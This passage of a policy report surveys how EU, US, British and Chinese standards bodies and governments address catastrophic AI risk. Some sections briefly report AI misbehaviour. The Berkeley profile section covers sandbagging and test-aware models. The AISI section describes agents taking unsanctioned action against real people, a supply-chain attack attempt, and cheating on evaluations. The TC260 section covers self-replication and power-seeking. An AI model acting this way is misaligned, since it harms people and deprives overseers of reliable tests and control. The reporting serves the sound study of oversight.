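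An Oracle executive wrote on LinkedIn that the company was proud to be at the forefront of AI standardisation and would help make the standards "ethical, trustworthy, and accessible to all". The Commission also defended industry's involvement, arguing that the standards need technical expertise, that companies are their main users, and that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups would exclude every company that provides AI systems. Hallensleben agreed with some of the criticism of industry's role, saying that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profits and that many participants prefer best practice to "enforceable requirements".

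Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. In the decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so.

Corporate dominance could explain why standards are weak, but it less clearly explains why they leave out catastrophic risk. The campaigners were worried about discrimination, surveillance and workers' rights. Apart from SaferAI, the civil society groups active in JTC 21 represent consumers, workers, children and equality bodies, and they would probably have used more seats to ask for stronger rules on those subjects.

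### More than three years for the first standard

By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays, which the Commission attributed to the novelty and technical complexity of the subject. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delays to keep the work at ISO, but they offered no proof. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, structure, scope, and how they fitted together.

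The Commission's revised request of 23 June 2025 set a deadline of 31 August, which JTC 21 missed. In October the standards bodies took what they called an "exceptional and temporary" step to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its enquiry vote would skip the formal vote that normally follows.

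Skipping the formal vote saves months, but it also removes a chance to correct mistakes, because JTC 21 then deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. A country that likes a draft overall but finds an error in it has to choose between voting no and accepting the error for now.

The EU also delayed its rules for high-risk systems. Most were due to apply in August 2026 and the rest a year later. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

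The first of the harmonised standards, EN 18286 on quality management, filled the role that 42001 might have had. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It took effect almost three years and five months after the first request.

The risk management standard was further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) records that the draft went to the national bodies for enquiry in May 2026. DIN still listed it as a draft in October. The Commission's request expires at the end of February 2027.

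The Act allows the Commission to write the rules itself, as "common specifications", if standards are late or inadequate. Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw favour this for politically contested digital products, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to issue common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

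### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Commission took a much faster route for general-purpose models. In autumn 2024 its AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has often warned about catastrophic risk. They published a first draft of the Code of Practice that November and the final version in July 2025. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in taking part, but the chairs wrote the text, and no national bodies voted on it.

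The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it lists four risks that every provider of such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. IEEE's superintelligence committee had the same worry in 2016.

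A provider that signs this chapter must write and follow a safety framework. The provider defines risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, and decides in advance which risks it will accept. Before release, it evaluates the model, adds safeguards and sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also look for systemic risks beyond the four on the list.

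The Code also covers management questions in more detail than 42001 does. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one commitment, lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign to people: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring that the management works. Those people must have enough money, staff, information and computing power to do the job.

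By the test used for other documents, this chapter clearly addresses catastrophic risk, because it names the dangers and sets out measures against them. But it shares the main weakness of the harmonised standards, because the provider proposes its own line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. Here, at least, the AI Office sees the provider's reasoning and can challenge it.

Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. The duties in the Act apply anyway, so a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Signing also brings a smaller legal benefit than following a harmonised standard, because only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

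Campaigners thought that industry still had influence over this route. Providers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on". But loss of control and weapons stayed in the final text, so industry influence does not always keep catastrophic risk out.

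### Why a standards committee did not write the Code

Timing is the simplest reason. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added one during negotiations, which were still under way when the Commission sent its first request to CEN and CENELEC. The new duties applied from August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. JTC 21 could not have met that date, since its first harmonised standard came out in July 2026.

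The subject was also changing quickly. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, gave standard-setting with SC 42's wide membership high marks for legitimacy but low marks for responsiveness and expertise. Fort thought a smaller group of like-minded governments would be better at setting safety thresholds for frontier models. The Commission's approach involved a similar trade-off, because a few appointed experts can work fast but have less claim to speak for everyone affected.

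The Act lets providers rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists. *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models only "as applicable", which leaves the Commission more room to wait.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November that the Commission had put off standards for general-purpose models to test the Code of Practice first, and that companies might not have legal certainty until at least 2030. As of late 2026, the Commission does not seem to have requested these standards.

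If the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models, the request must go to one or more of the three European standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications. JTC 21 is the most likely author. The Commission left ETSI out of the 2023 request, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had too much influence there. Provisions on loss of control would then need the support of national bodies in a weighted vote, which the Code's chairs did not have to win.

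## The United States from general AI guidance to a frontier risk standard

The United States has no counterpart to the Commission's standardisation request. Its federal government publishes guidance on AI and leaves formal standards mostly to private organisations, which decide for themselves what to work on. The guidance first included catastrophic risk in 2023. In June 2026 a private committee asked for volunteers to write a formal standard on the risks of frontier AI.

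### NIST, ANSI and INCITS

NIST, a federal agency, issues AI guidance on its own authority. ANSI is a private non-profit that represents the United States at ISO. It accredits the organisations that write standards but doesn't write them itself. In a submission to the White House, ANSI (2025) described itself as the coordinator of a private-sector-led system and said its membership represents more than 270,000 companies and organisations.

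The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) is one of the accredited developers. Its AI committee, INCITS/AI, is the American mirror committee for SC 42, so people who write American AI standards also help decide how the United States votes in SC 42.

Any organisation or individual can join INCITS by signing an agreement and paying the fees, according to INCITS's *Where IT all begins*. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, sells the memberships. Even NIST has to buy one, and a June 2026 procurement notice, Govly's *Sole Source Membership Procurement* (2026), shows the agency planning to pay ITI for a year's membership with a seat on INCITS's executive board. In December, ITI (2026) also proposed a unified federal approach to regulating frontier AI.

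NIST can also write formal standards. In July 2025, it set out procedures for its information technology laboratory to develop American National Standards (NIST, 2025). The laboratory must announce each project and give everyone directly affected a fair chance to take part. But NIST's main documents on AI risk are guidance, and it did not use these procedures for them.

### One sentence on catastrophe

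NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, a month before ISO/IEC 23894 came out. Under the framework's four functions, an organisation governs its risk management, maps a system's risks in context, measures them and then manages them. As with the ISO/IEC standards, each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate.

NIST set one limit on that freedom. When a system presents unacceptable risks, such as when "catastrophic risks are present", NIST says "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO/IEC 23894 contains a similar instruction.

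NIST's framework therefore barely meets the test used for other documents of whether they address catastrophic risk. It names the danger and gives a measure, which is to stop, but it doesn't describe what a catastrophic risk from AI would look like or how a developer would find one. In the earlier example, the company whose model could guide a novice through making a pathogen would have a clear reason to halt the release once its testers had discovered this, but NIST had not told the company to check for this ability.

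On loss of control, the framework recommends that organisations have ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. This is sensible advice for most systems, but it doesn't cover a system that has a reason to resist those measures.

NIST did take a broad view of who AI could harm. ANSI's *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure* quotes it as writing that AI risks can "be bigger than an enterprise, span organizations, and lead to societal impacts", though NIST thought this was also true of traditional software.

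### The Berkeley profile

NIST expected others to adapt the framework to particular technologies and uses, in documents called profiles. While drafting the framework, it indicated that organisations would need more practical guidance on catastrophic events. Anthony Barrett and other researchers wrote recommendations to meet that need, and several of them went on to write a profile at the University of California, Berkeley, for the most capable models. The first version came out in 2023, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) updated it.

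The profile keeps NIST's structure and describes what a frontier developer should do at each point. The table shows some of the steps the Berkeley group gave high priority.

| What NIST asks every organisation to do | What the Berkeley profile asks a frontier developer to do |
|---|---|
| Understand a system's purposes and context (Map 1.1) | Identify foreseeable misuse, including help with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
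| Determine and document its risk tolerance (Map 1.5) | Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks |
| Assess the likelihood and size of each impact (Map 5.1) | Work out whether the model could cause a catastrophe, through misuse, dangerous emergent behaviour or many failures at once |
| Choose ways to measure the most significant risks (Measure 1.1) | Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities |
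| Consider how to track risks that are hard to measure (Measure 3.2) | Keep tracking important risks, such as badly specified objectives, even without a way to measure them |
| Decide whether to go ahead (Manage 1.1) | Update all of these steps before each major decision to develop or deploy |
| Plan responses to high-priority risks (Manage 1.3) | Consider independent audits, increasing scale gradually and releasing the model in stages |

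The profile lists loss of control among the factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic. The 2025 version also covers in more detail two behaviours that would undermine ordinary testing. A model may "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of its dangerous abilities, or it may be aware enough of its situation to recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Some of the catastrophic harms in the Berkeley profile are near-term harms on a larger scale, such as "correlated bias and discrimination". An applicant rejected by one employer's biased model can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use products built on the same model, the same people may be rejected everywhere. The profile also covers fundamental rights and the environment, so a document on catastrophic risk evidently doesn't have to neglect present harms.

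Barrett and colleagues applied the guidance retrospectively to existing models and mapped it to ISO/IEC 23894 and the EU's AI Act. Despite the word "standards" in its title, the profile did not go through a standards body. Developers can ignore it, and no auditor can certify them against it. Still, it is evidence that a general framework can accommodate specific measures against catastrophe. A university group added them two years before SC 42 began its first chatbot testing project.

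### Weapons but not loss of control

NIST released its own profile for generative AI in July 2024. It lists 12 risks and more than 200 actions for dealing with them, according to *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a short summary from an organisation that contributed comments. One risk is that a model could make it easier to get information or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the others are nearer-term, such as false statements, privacy, bias and intellectual property.

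NIST's list does not include loss of control. The closest entry covers how people relate to AI systems, including the danger of trusting them too much. NIST explained that it focused on risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This explanation is unusually direct evidence of why a public body omitted the subject, and the reasoning resembles the Commission's preference for consolidated findings over experimental research.

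The same summer, NIST also produced a draft devoted to misuse. The author was the US AI Safety Institute, a centre within the agency, and the draft, known as AI 800-1, was called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. ("Dual-use" refers to technology with both peaceful and harmful uses.) Its advice covers most of the steps in a frontier safety framework:

- Write threat profiles that describe who might misuse the model and how, with the help of outside experts.
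- Estimate how much the model would help such a person compared with other resources, including other models.
- Protect the model against theft.
- Test for dangerous abilities, and describe the tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

The institute, a government agency, wrote guidance even though it admitted that "methods to evaluate safeguards are nascent" and that tests in isolation are a poor guide to the likelihood or severity of real-world harm. However, guidance doesn't have to support a certificate or win a ballot.

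Some respondents wanted the draft to go further. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, asked NIST to specify which models the guidance was for and to recommend that developers of the most capable ones adopt safety frameworks. It also advised against deciding whether to release a model by comparing its estimated risk with a limit on probability and severity, as aviation does. It wanted NIST to allow for limits based on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, which would have brought the guidance closer to what the developers were already doing.

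A second draft of the misuse guidance, AI 800-1, followed in January 2025. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a talk by the head of NIST's AI research, measurement and standards division, included a timeline of the main AI guidance and standards. The timeline lists the risk framework, the generative AI profile and four ISO/IEC standards, but not AI 800-1. Either NIST had not finished the misuse guidance by July 2026 or it no longer considered it a priority.

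### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

By then the government had re-established the AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The change came in June 2025, and NIST was still using the new name in July 2026. According to Schlenoff, CAISI works with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving AI security, and it assesses the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI.

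The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has "standards" in its name, but NIST's Information Technology Laboratory leads most of the agency's standards work and maintains the risk framework. In slides from March, NIST (2026) assigned CAISI to evaluate models for national security risks before release. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements on such tests with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements*, 2026).

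The government dropped the word "safety" but kept working on dangerous capabilities. A model that helps an enemy design a weapon is clearly a matter of national security. Loss of control is harder to classify that way, because the threat may come from a developer's own system with no enemy involved.

CAISI's most visible standards work is on AI agents. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) reports that CAISI's acting director, Austin Mayron, presented this work in February as a way to help industry adopt agents through voluntary standards. CAISI had also asked the public for information on agent security. NIST's laboratory published a paper on how to identify agents and control their permissions, and received more than 600 emails in response.

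These measures could help with both near-term and catastrophic risks. If every agent has an identity and limited permissions, a bank can trace a mistaken payment, and an operator has a better chance of cutting off an agent that starts doing something dangerous. But the project's main purpose is to make agents secure enough for ordinary business.

NIST still discusses frontier risk. A workshop in May 2026 covered how developers and governments should share information about it. The slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish sharing safety knowledge continuously from formally reporting an incident to an authority.

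The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It then announced voluntary commitments with leading developers. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) described these commitments as a path toward self-regulation.

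### The developers ask for separate treatment

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, commented on NIST's work twice, a year apart. In September 2024 it welcomed the draft on misuse, including its advice on security, and agreed that the science of frontier safety was "still relatively immature" (Frontier Model Forum, 2024). It asked NIST to be clearer about which experts developers should consult. For biological threats, it wanted virologists, microbiologists and others with laboratory experience.

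The Forum also argued that developers should judge the danger of weapons by marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine or other tools. A chatbot that repeats what anyone can find in a library has probably not made an attack more likely. In a footnote, the Forum took the opposite approach to bias, where what matters is whether a system is biased at all. A hiring tool that discriminates exactly as much as the recruiters it replaced still treats applicants unfairly.

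This is a real difference between the two kinds of testing, but measuring marginal risk can miss a gradual increase in risk. If each new model is compared with the models already on sale, the baseline rises with every release, and small increases could add up to a large one. OpenAI's framework avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. The Forum did not propose a fixed date for the baseline.

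Its other main concern was openness. NIST had asked developers to describe their tests in enough detail to reproduce them. The Forum warned that publishing everything could help attackers and spoil the tests, because the questions could end up in the training data of later models. It suggested disclosing some prompts and keeping the rest secret. That is reasonable, but it creates a problem for a formal standard, which anyone can buy. A committee can publish a method for measuring bias in full, but it would have to be much more careful about publishing a test of whether a model can design a pathogen.

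A year later NIST was planning a "zero draft" on testing AI, one of two texts it wrote to give standards bodies a starting point. Frontier Model Forum (2025) responded to NIST's outline by arguing that testing frontier AI differs in kind from testing other AI. It gave the example of a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The program can make mistakes, but testers know its inputs, the correct outputs and roughly what could go wrong. Nobody can write a comparable list for a general-purpose model, whose abilities may be unclear even to its developer.

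Frontier testers therefore start by imagining an attacker. They work out the steps of an attack and check whether the model would help with the hardest ones. Some of the harms could be irreversible, rapid and very large, so testers can't wait to learn from accidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that frontier frameworks, unlike traditional risk management, have to prepare for capabilities and risks that don't exist yet.

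The Forum recommended putting separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI in an appendix to the NIST draft. It wanted this guidance to extend existing standards without replacing them, and it asked NIST to contribute the result to SC 42.

Its argument is stronger on what to test than on how to test it, since benchmarking and red teaming, the methods in SC 42's chatbot project, work for both kinds of testing. The hard part is deciding which abilities matter and how much help is too much, and a general testing standard is unlikely to settle that. An appendix is a proportionate answer because it lets the frontier guidance share any methods that apply to both kinds of testing.

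The developers also had an interest in the outcome. The Forum asked NIST to draw on "these and similar emerging practices", meaning those described in its own technical reports. A standard written this way would be practical, because companies already follow much of it, but it might also require no more than they already do. The letter is still hard to reconcile with the view that frontier developers wanted to keep catastrophic risk out of standards altogether.

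### INCITS project 594

Nine months later, INCITS had a project much like the one the Forum had asked for. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June, invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to help write INCITS 594, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. The standard is meant to cover the most advanced general-purpose systems and every stage of risk management. ANSI said these systems could pose unique risks to the public, "including the potential creation of advanced cybersecurity or biological threats".

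Here an established standards developer has clearly made catastrophic risk the main subject of a project. The project may or may not cover loss of control. ANSI's two examples are both about misuse, but the word "including" leaves room for others, and Rohit Israni, who chairs INCITS/AI, spoke of "increasingly autonomous and capable systems". The word "unique" could also cause disputes, because a drafter could use it to exclude risks that other kinds of AI share, even if frontier AI makes them much worse.

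ANSI did not name the project's proposer or publish a list of participants. The Forum is an obvious candidate for proposer. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, was one of two people ANSI quoted, and he said the standard would ensure that frontier risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". But any member of INCITS/AI could have proposed the project, and nobody has publicly claimed to have done so.

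Meserole also moderated a panel on the project at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July. The draft agenda, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), lists the speakers as Jesse Dunietz of NIST, Kim Lucy of Microsoft and Deepika Raman, who co-wrote the Berkeley profile. People who had worked on the subject in government, industry and academia were now discussing one formal standard. The agenda lists no speaker from a consumer group or trade union.

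The agenda describes the framework as "newly approved", as did ANSI's preview of 22 June (ANSI, 2026). The phrase almost certainly means that INCITS had approved the project, not a finished standard. ANSI was still recruiting people to write the text six days before the preview, and a committee could hardly have drafted, balloted and approved a standard in that time.

According to the agenda, the framework also draws on leading developers' published risk management processes and complements existing governance. Existing governance in the United States includes ISO/IEC 23894, which INCITS has adopted and ANSI sells. So 594 could become the kind of frontier supplement that the general ISO/IEC standards allow for but do not contain.

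ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), an account of the summit, gives some idea of the difficulties. Speakers discussed three of them:

- Data on AI catastrophes do not exist, so capability thresholds and threat modelling may have to substitute for them.
- A standard has to be abstract enough to last while the technology changes.
- Auditors are used to checking products that stay the same, while developers keep updating and retraining their models.

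The first two conflict. An instruction to set a threshold for biological risk would remain good advice for decades, but it would let each company choose its own threshold, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. A standard that specified a test score would be much easier to audit but might be useless within a year.

ANSI's account also puts less emphasis than the Forum did on how different frontier AI is. It describes risk assessment as "well-established practice" and much of the remaining work as fitting AI into systems that organisations already have. The disagreement is partly one of tone, since the Forum also wanted to build on existing standards, but it could affect what the standard says. Drafters who start from established practice may write another list of procedures, whereas following the Forum's argument would mean naming specific threats and thresholds.

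INCITS does not seem to have released a draft by late 2026, so it is unclear which approach has prevailed. The project is still at an early stage and shows that INCITS was willing to start, which is easier than agreeing on a text.

### A survey of gaps from the same spring

Three months before the call for volunteers, ANSI publicised an AI standards survey that had quite different priorities. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) describes the survey by ASCET, a partnership between NIST and the standards developer ASTM International. ANSI and IEEE are among the organisations that help run ASCET.

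The scan looked for subjects where standards are missing, insufficient or fragmented. ANSI's summary names bias, the origin and history of data, and how people interact with AI and interpret its output. It also lists recommendations, such as developing ways to interpret AI systems and setting priorities for each sector. It does not mention frontier AI, weapons or loss of control.

ANSI's summary does not show whether the full scan covers frontier risk, because it includes only a few findings and ASCET provides the full report only on request. Bias still came first in the summary's list of gaps in 2026, although standards bodies had been writing about it since 2017, with IEEE's P7003 and later work at SC 42. People who consider bias standards unfinished therefore have an honest reason to keep working on them.

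But 594 shows that American standards bodies could start on frontier risk before finishing their work on bias. INCITS is a separate organisation with its own members, who didn't need ASCET's permission. The two efforts may compete for experts and money, but a list of near-term gaps doesn't prevent a committee from opening a project on something else.

### How an American standard could become an international one

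An American standard has no special status at ISO and IEC. To turn one into an international standard, ANSI would usually propose a project to SC 42 and offer the American text as a first draft. A national body can also use a fast-track procedure to submit an existing standard directly for the enquiry vote. This skips the drafting stages but gives other countries less opportunity to change the text before they vote.

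An American developer has to consider early whether to submit a standard to ISO or to the joint committee of ISO and IEC, because the notice that opens a project, which ASA Standards provides to its committees, includes the question. ANSI's announcement of 594 mentioned no such plan. The link through INCITS/AI would make submission fairly easy, since that committee already prepares the American positions for SC 42.

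Other countries would still have to agree. SC 42 had 49 P-members in September 2025. If all of them voted on a proposal, 17 votes against would stop it. If it passed and only those 49 voted on the enquiry draft, 13 negative votes would block the draft. The United States had opposed several projects with Asian editors in October 2024, and those editors' countries might be reluctant to support an American project.

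The way American officials describe standards could make this harder. Schlenoff's slides call for "standards that reinforce US dominance in AI", and NIST's slides from March list combating "adversaries' growing influence" as an aim of standards work. Delegates from China, or from European countries with their own rules to defend, could reasonably wonder whose interests a frontier standard from Washington would serve.

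Fort preferred a small group of like-minded governments for setting safety thresholds, but thought the United States and China could work together on process and management standards, such as incident response plans. If 594 only describes how to manage frontier risk, it will fall into the process and management category. If INCITS adds thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the standard will be more useful for preventing a catastrophe but probably harder to get through SC 42.

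## Britain and China, where government set the frontier agenda

The British and Chinese governments raised the subject of frontier risk, whereas in the United States a private committee opened the first formal project on it. Britain invited other governments to Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, and China signed the summit's declaration. In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published a framework that covered weapons and loss of control. If government attention were enough to produce standards on catastrophic risk, both countries should have them by now.

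### Who does what in Britain

BSI, Britain's national standards body, took up the ethics of intelligent machines early. BS 8611, its guide to the ethical design of robots, came out in 2016, the same year as IEEE's first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and covers hazards such as deception and loss of privacy. In 2023 BSI published BS 30440, a framework for validating AI products used in healthcare. It has also adopted the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a British standard. These documents are about ordinary products and the organisations that make them.

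The AI Standards Hub is a government-supported partnership between BSI, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and the National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for measurement. A law firm's note on the pilot, Whittaker's *UK AI Standards Hub launched as part of UK AI strategy*, lists the Hub's aims as practical tools for business, educational material and more British involvement in global standards. The Hub helps people find, understand and influence standards, but it doesn't write them. Its own publications include landscape surveys, gap analyses and policy recommendations.

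The Hub seems to be good at this. Oxford Information Labs' *AI Standards Hub pilot evaluation report* (2023) found that nearly 70% of survey respondents thought the Hub was already helping the British AI community to influence standards. The Hub's stated priorities are mostly about who takes part. Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), a project summary for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, mentions civil society, human rights expertise and accessible procedures, but not frontier AI. The Hub has not ignored frontier AI, though, since one of its people worked on the Oxford comparison of safety frameworks with ISO standards.

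The third organisation is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of a government department. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests advanced models, studies how to make them safer and advises the government, but it has no formal role in making standards.

### Why frontier risk went to a new institute

A few days before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* named misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks to discuss. The government also asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies. A BSI committee could have started turning those policies into a standard. The government does not seem to have publicly explained why it preferred a new institute, but some practical reasons are obvious.

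Nobody knew what the models could do, and finding out requires access to a model before its release, computing power and people who know how to run the tests. Some tests also need secret information. AISI argued in October 2024 that state-backed evaluators can bring national security expertise that others lack. BSI's committees are made up of volunteers who write standards for sale, so they are poorly placed to test whether a chatbot can help design a nerve agent.

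The institute was also quick. By February 2024, AISI had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, brought in 23 researchers and begun testing models before release. That was enough time for an ISO committee to hold only one proposal ballot. In May 2024 the institute reported test results on leading models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities.

AISI has also studied harms short of catastrophe, including whether chatbots misinform voters, how the phrasing of a question makes models more sycophantic, and how to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. But after 2023, people in Britain who wanted to work on weapons or loss of control had a well-funded place to do it outside the standards system. That probably made them less likely to spend years on a BSI committee.

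A serious weakness of the arrangement is that AISI cannot make developers do anything. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models, but point out that it has no legal power to demand access and depends on the developers' goodwill. Its director said in March 2025 that companies share unreleased models because they want to know about any dangers in them (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). That motive may not last if test results start to delay profitable releases.

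Hersey also reported the director's view that people should not expect mature standards for AI applications already in use while developers are looking ahead to far more disruptive technology. This suggests that rapid change makes it hard to write good standards for near-term harm as well as catastrophic risk, although people usually argue that only catastrophic risk is too immature a subject for standards.

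### The government did send one text to a standards body

The British government has turned its guidance into a formal standard before, for security. It wrote a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI and submitted it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard, as the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains. ETSI published the result in 2025 as TS 104 223.

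The code deals with attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data and theft. Like other security standards, it could help with both near-term and catastrophic risks. But it doesn't require anyone to test whether a model could help make a weapon, or to prevent a model from evading control.

Security engineers had decades of accepted practice that the government could adapt to AI, and many ordinary companies needed the advice. For weapons and loss of control, which AISI studied, the government had only a research programme and a few developers' policies. The government also chose ETSI over BSI and SC 42, the main AI committee, so a government may bypass that committee even when it has a finished text.

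### AISI's statement of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 the institute moved closer to writing standards with AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). In September the prime minister had committed at the United Nations to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI wrote that AI progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". It called for new technical practices and controls, and was especially concerned about risks that now arise during development, before a company releases a system.

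This emphasis differs from that of most documents discussed so far. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control for deployment, and OpenAI's framework relies heavily on tests before release. A check at release does little to prevent harm from a model that its developer is still training, testing or using internally.

AISI had recent experience of the problem. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents it was testing took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In October it described how it had changed the security of its tests and what work remained.

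In 2016, IEEE's superintelligence committee recommended that developers test potentially unsafe systems in secure environments. Ten years later, a government institute that specialises in such tests was still working out how to run them safely. The science was therefore immature, as defenders of the standards bodies maintain. But the incident is also a reason not to wait for the science to mature, because a short standard on isolating agents during tests would be useful well before anyone can measure loss of control precisely.

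AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", which partly reflects its lack of legal power to do so. Instead, it would contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort, and it hoped the resulting best practice "could later inform formal technical standards". Developers and AISI would first agree on what works, and standards bodies might write it down afterwards.

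Other parts of the British government were less cautious. In a press release the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office said the government would explore strengthening a cyber security bill to protect essential services from AI risks, including systems that "evade human oversight". The government was also looking at how organisations could identify and report near misses. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, and promised to legislate where necessary.

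*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The missing elements include a definition of acceptable risk, independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop dangerous development or deployment. ISO/IEC 42001 does not define acceptable risk either. A standard could help fill that gap, but only if someone with authority decides how much risk is acceptable.

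### The standards administration and TC260

The state has a much more direct role in China. The Standardization Administration of China, part of the government's market regulator, approves national standards and represents the country at ISO and IEC. Standards with the prefix GB are mandatory and those with GB/T are recommended, though a regulator can make a recommended standard hard to avoid.

Technical committees write the texts. The committee for information technology has an AI subcommittee that mirrors SC 42 and handles subjects such as terminology. A separate committee, TC260, handles security and works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, the regulator orchestrated the release of TC260's first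 AI safety framework and uses the annual updates to keep its influence over AI safety.

This makes TC260 a useful comparison with SC 42. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. If the Chinese state wants a standard on catastrophic risk, it doesn't have to persuade industry delegations in other countries.

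### The 2024 and 2025 frameworks

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. In the introduction, TC260 said it wanted to promote consensus among governments, companies and others and to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal China had made the year before. So the framework was partly for foreign readers.

By the test used for other documents, the framework addresses catastrophic risk, from both misuse and loss of control. On misuse, TC260 warned that AI could reduce the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material about them out of their training data. On loss of control, it raised the possibility that future systems would acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take power from people. The framework is much closer to IEEE's abandoned chapter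 than to anything in ISO/IEC 42001 or 23894.

The second version followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure of the first but refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They thought the treatment of weapons and labour-market effects had also developed significantly.

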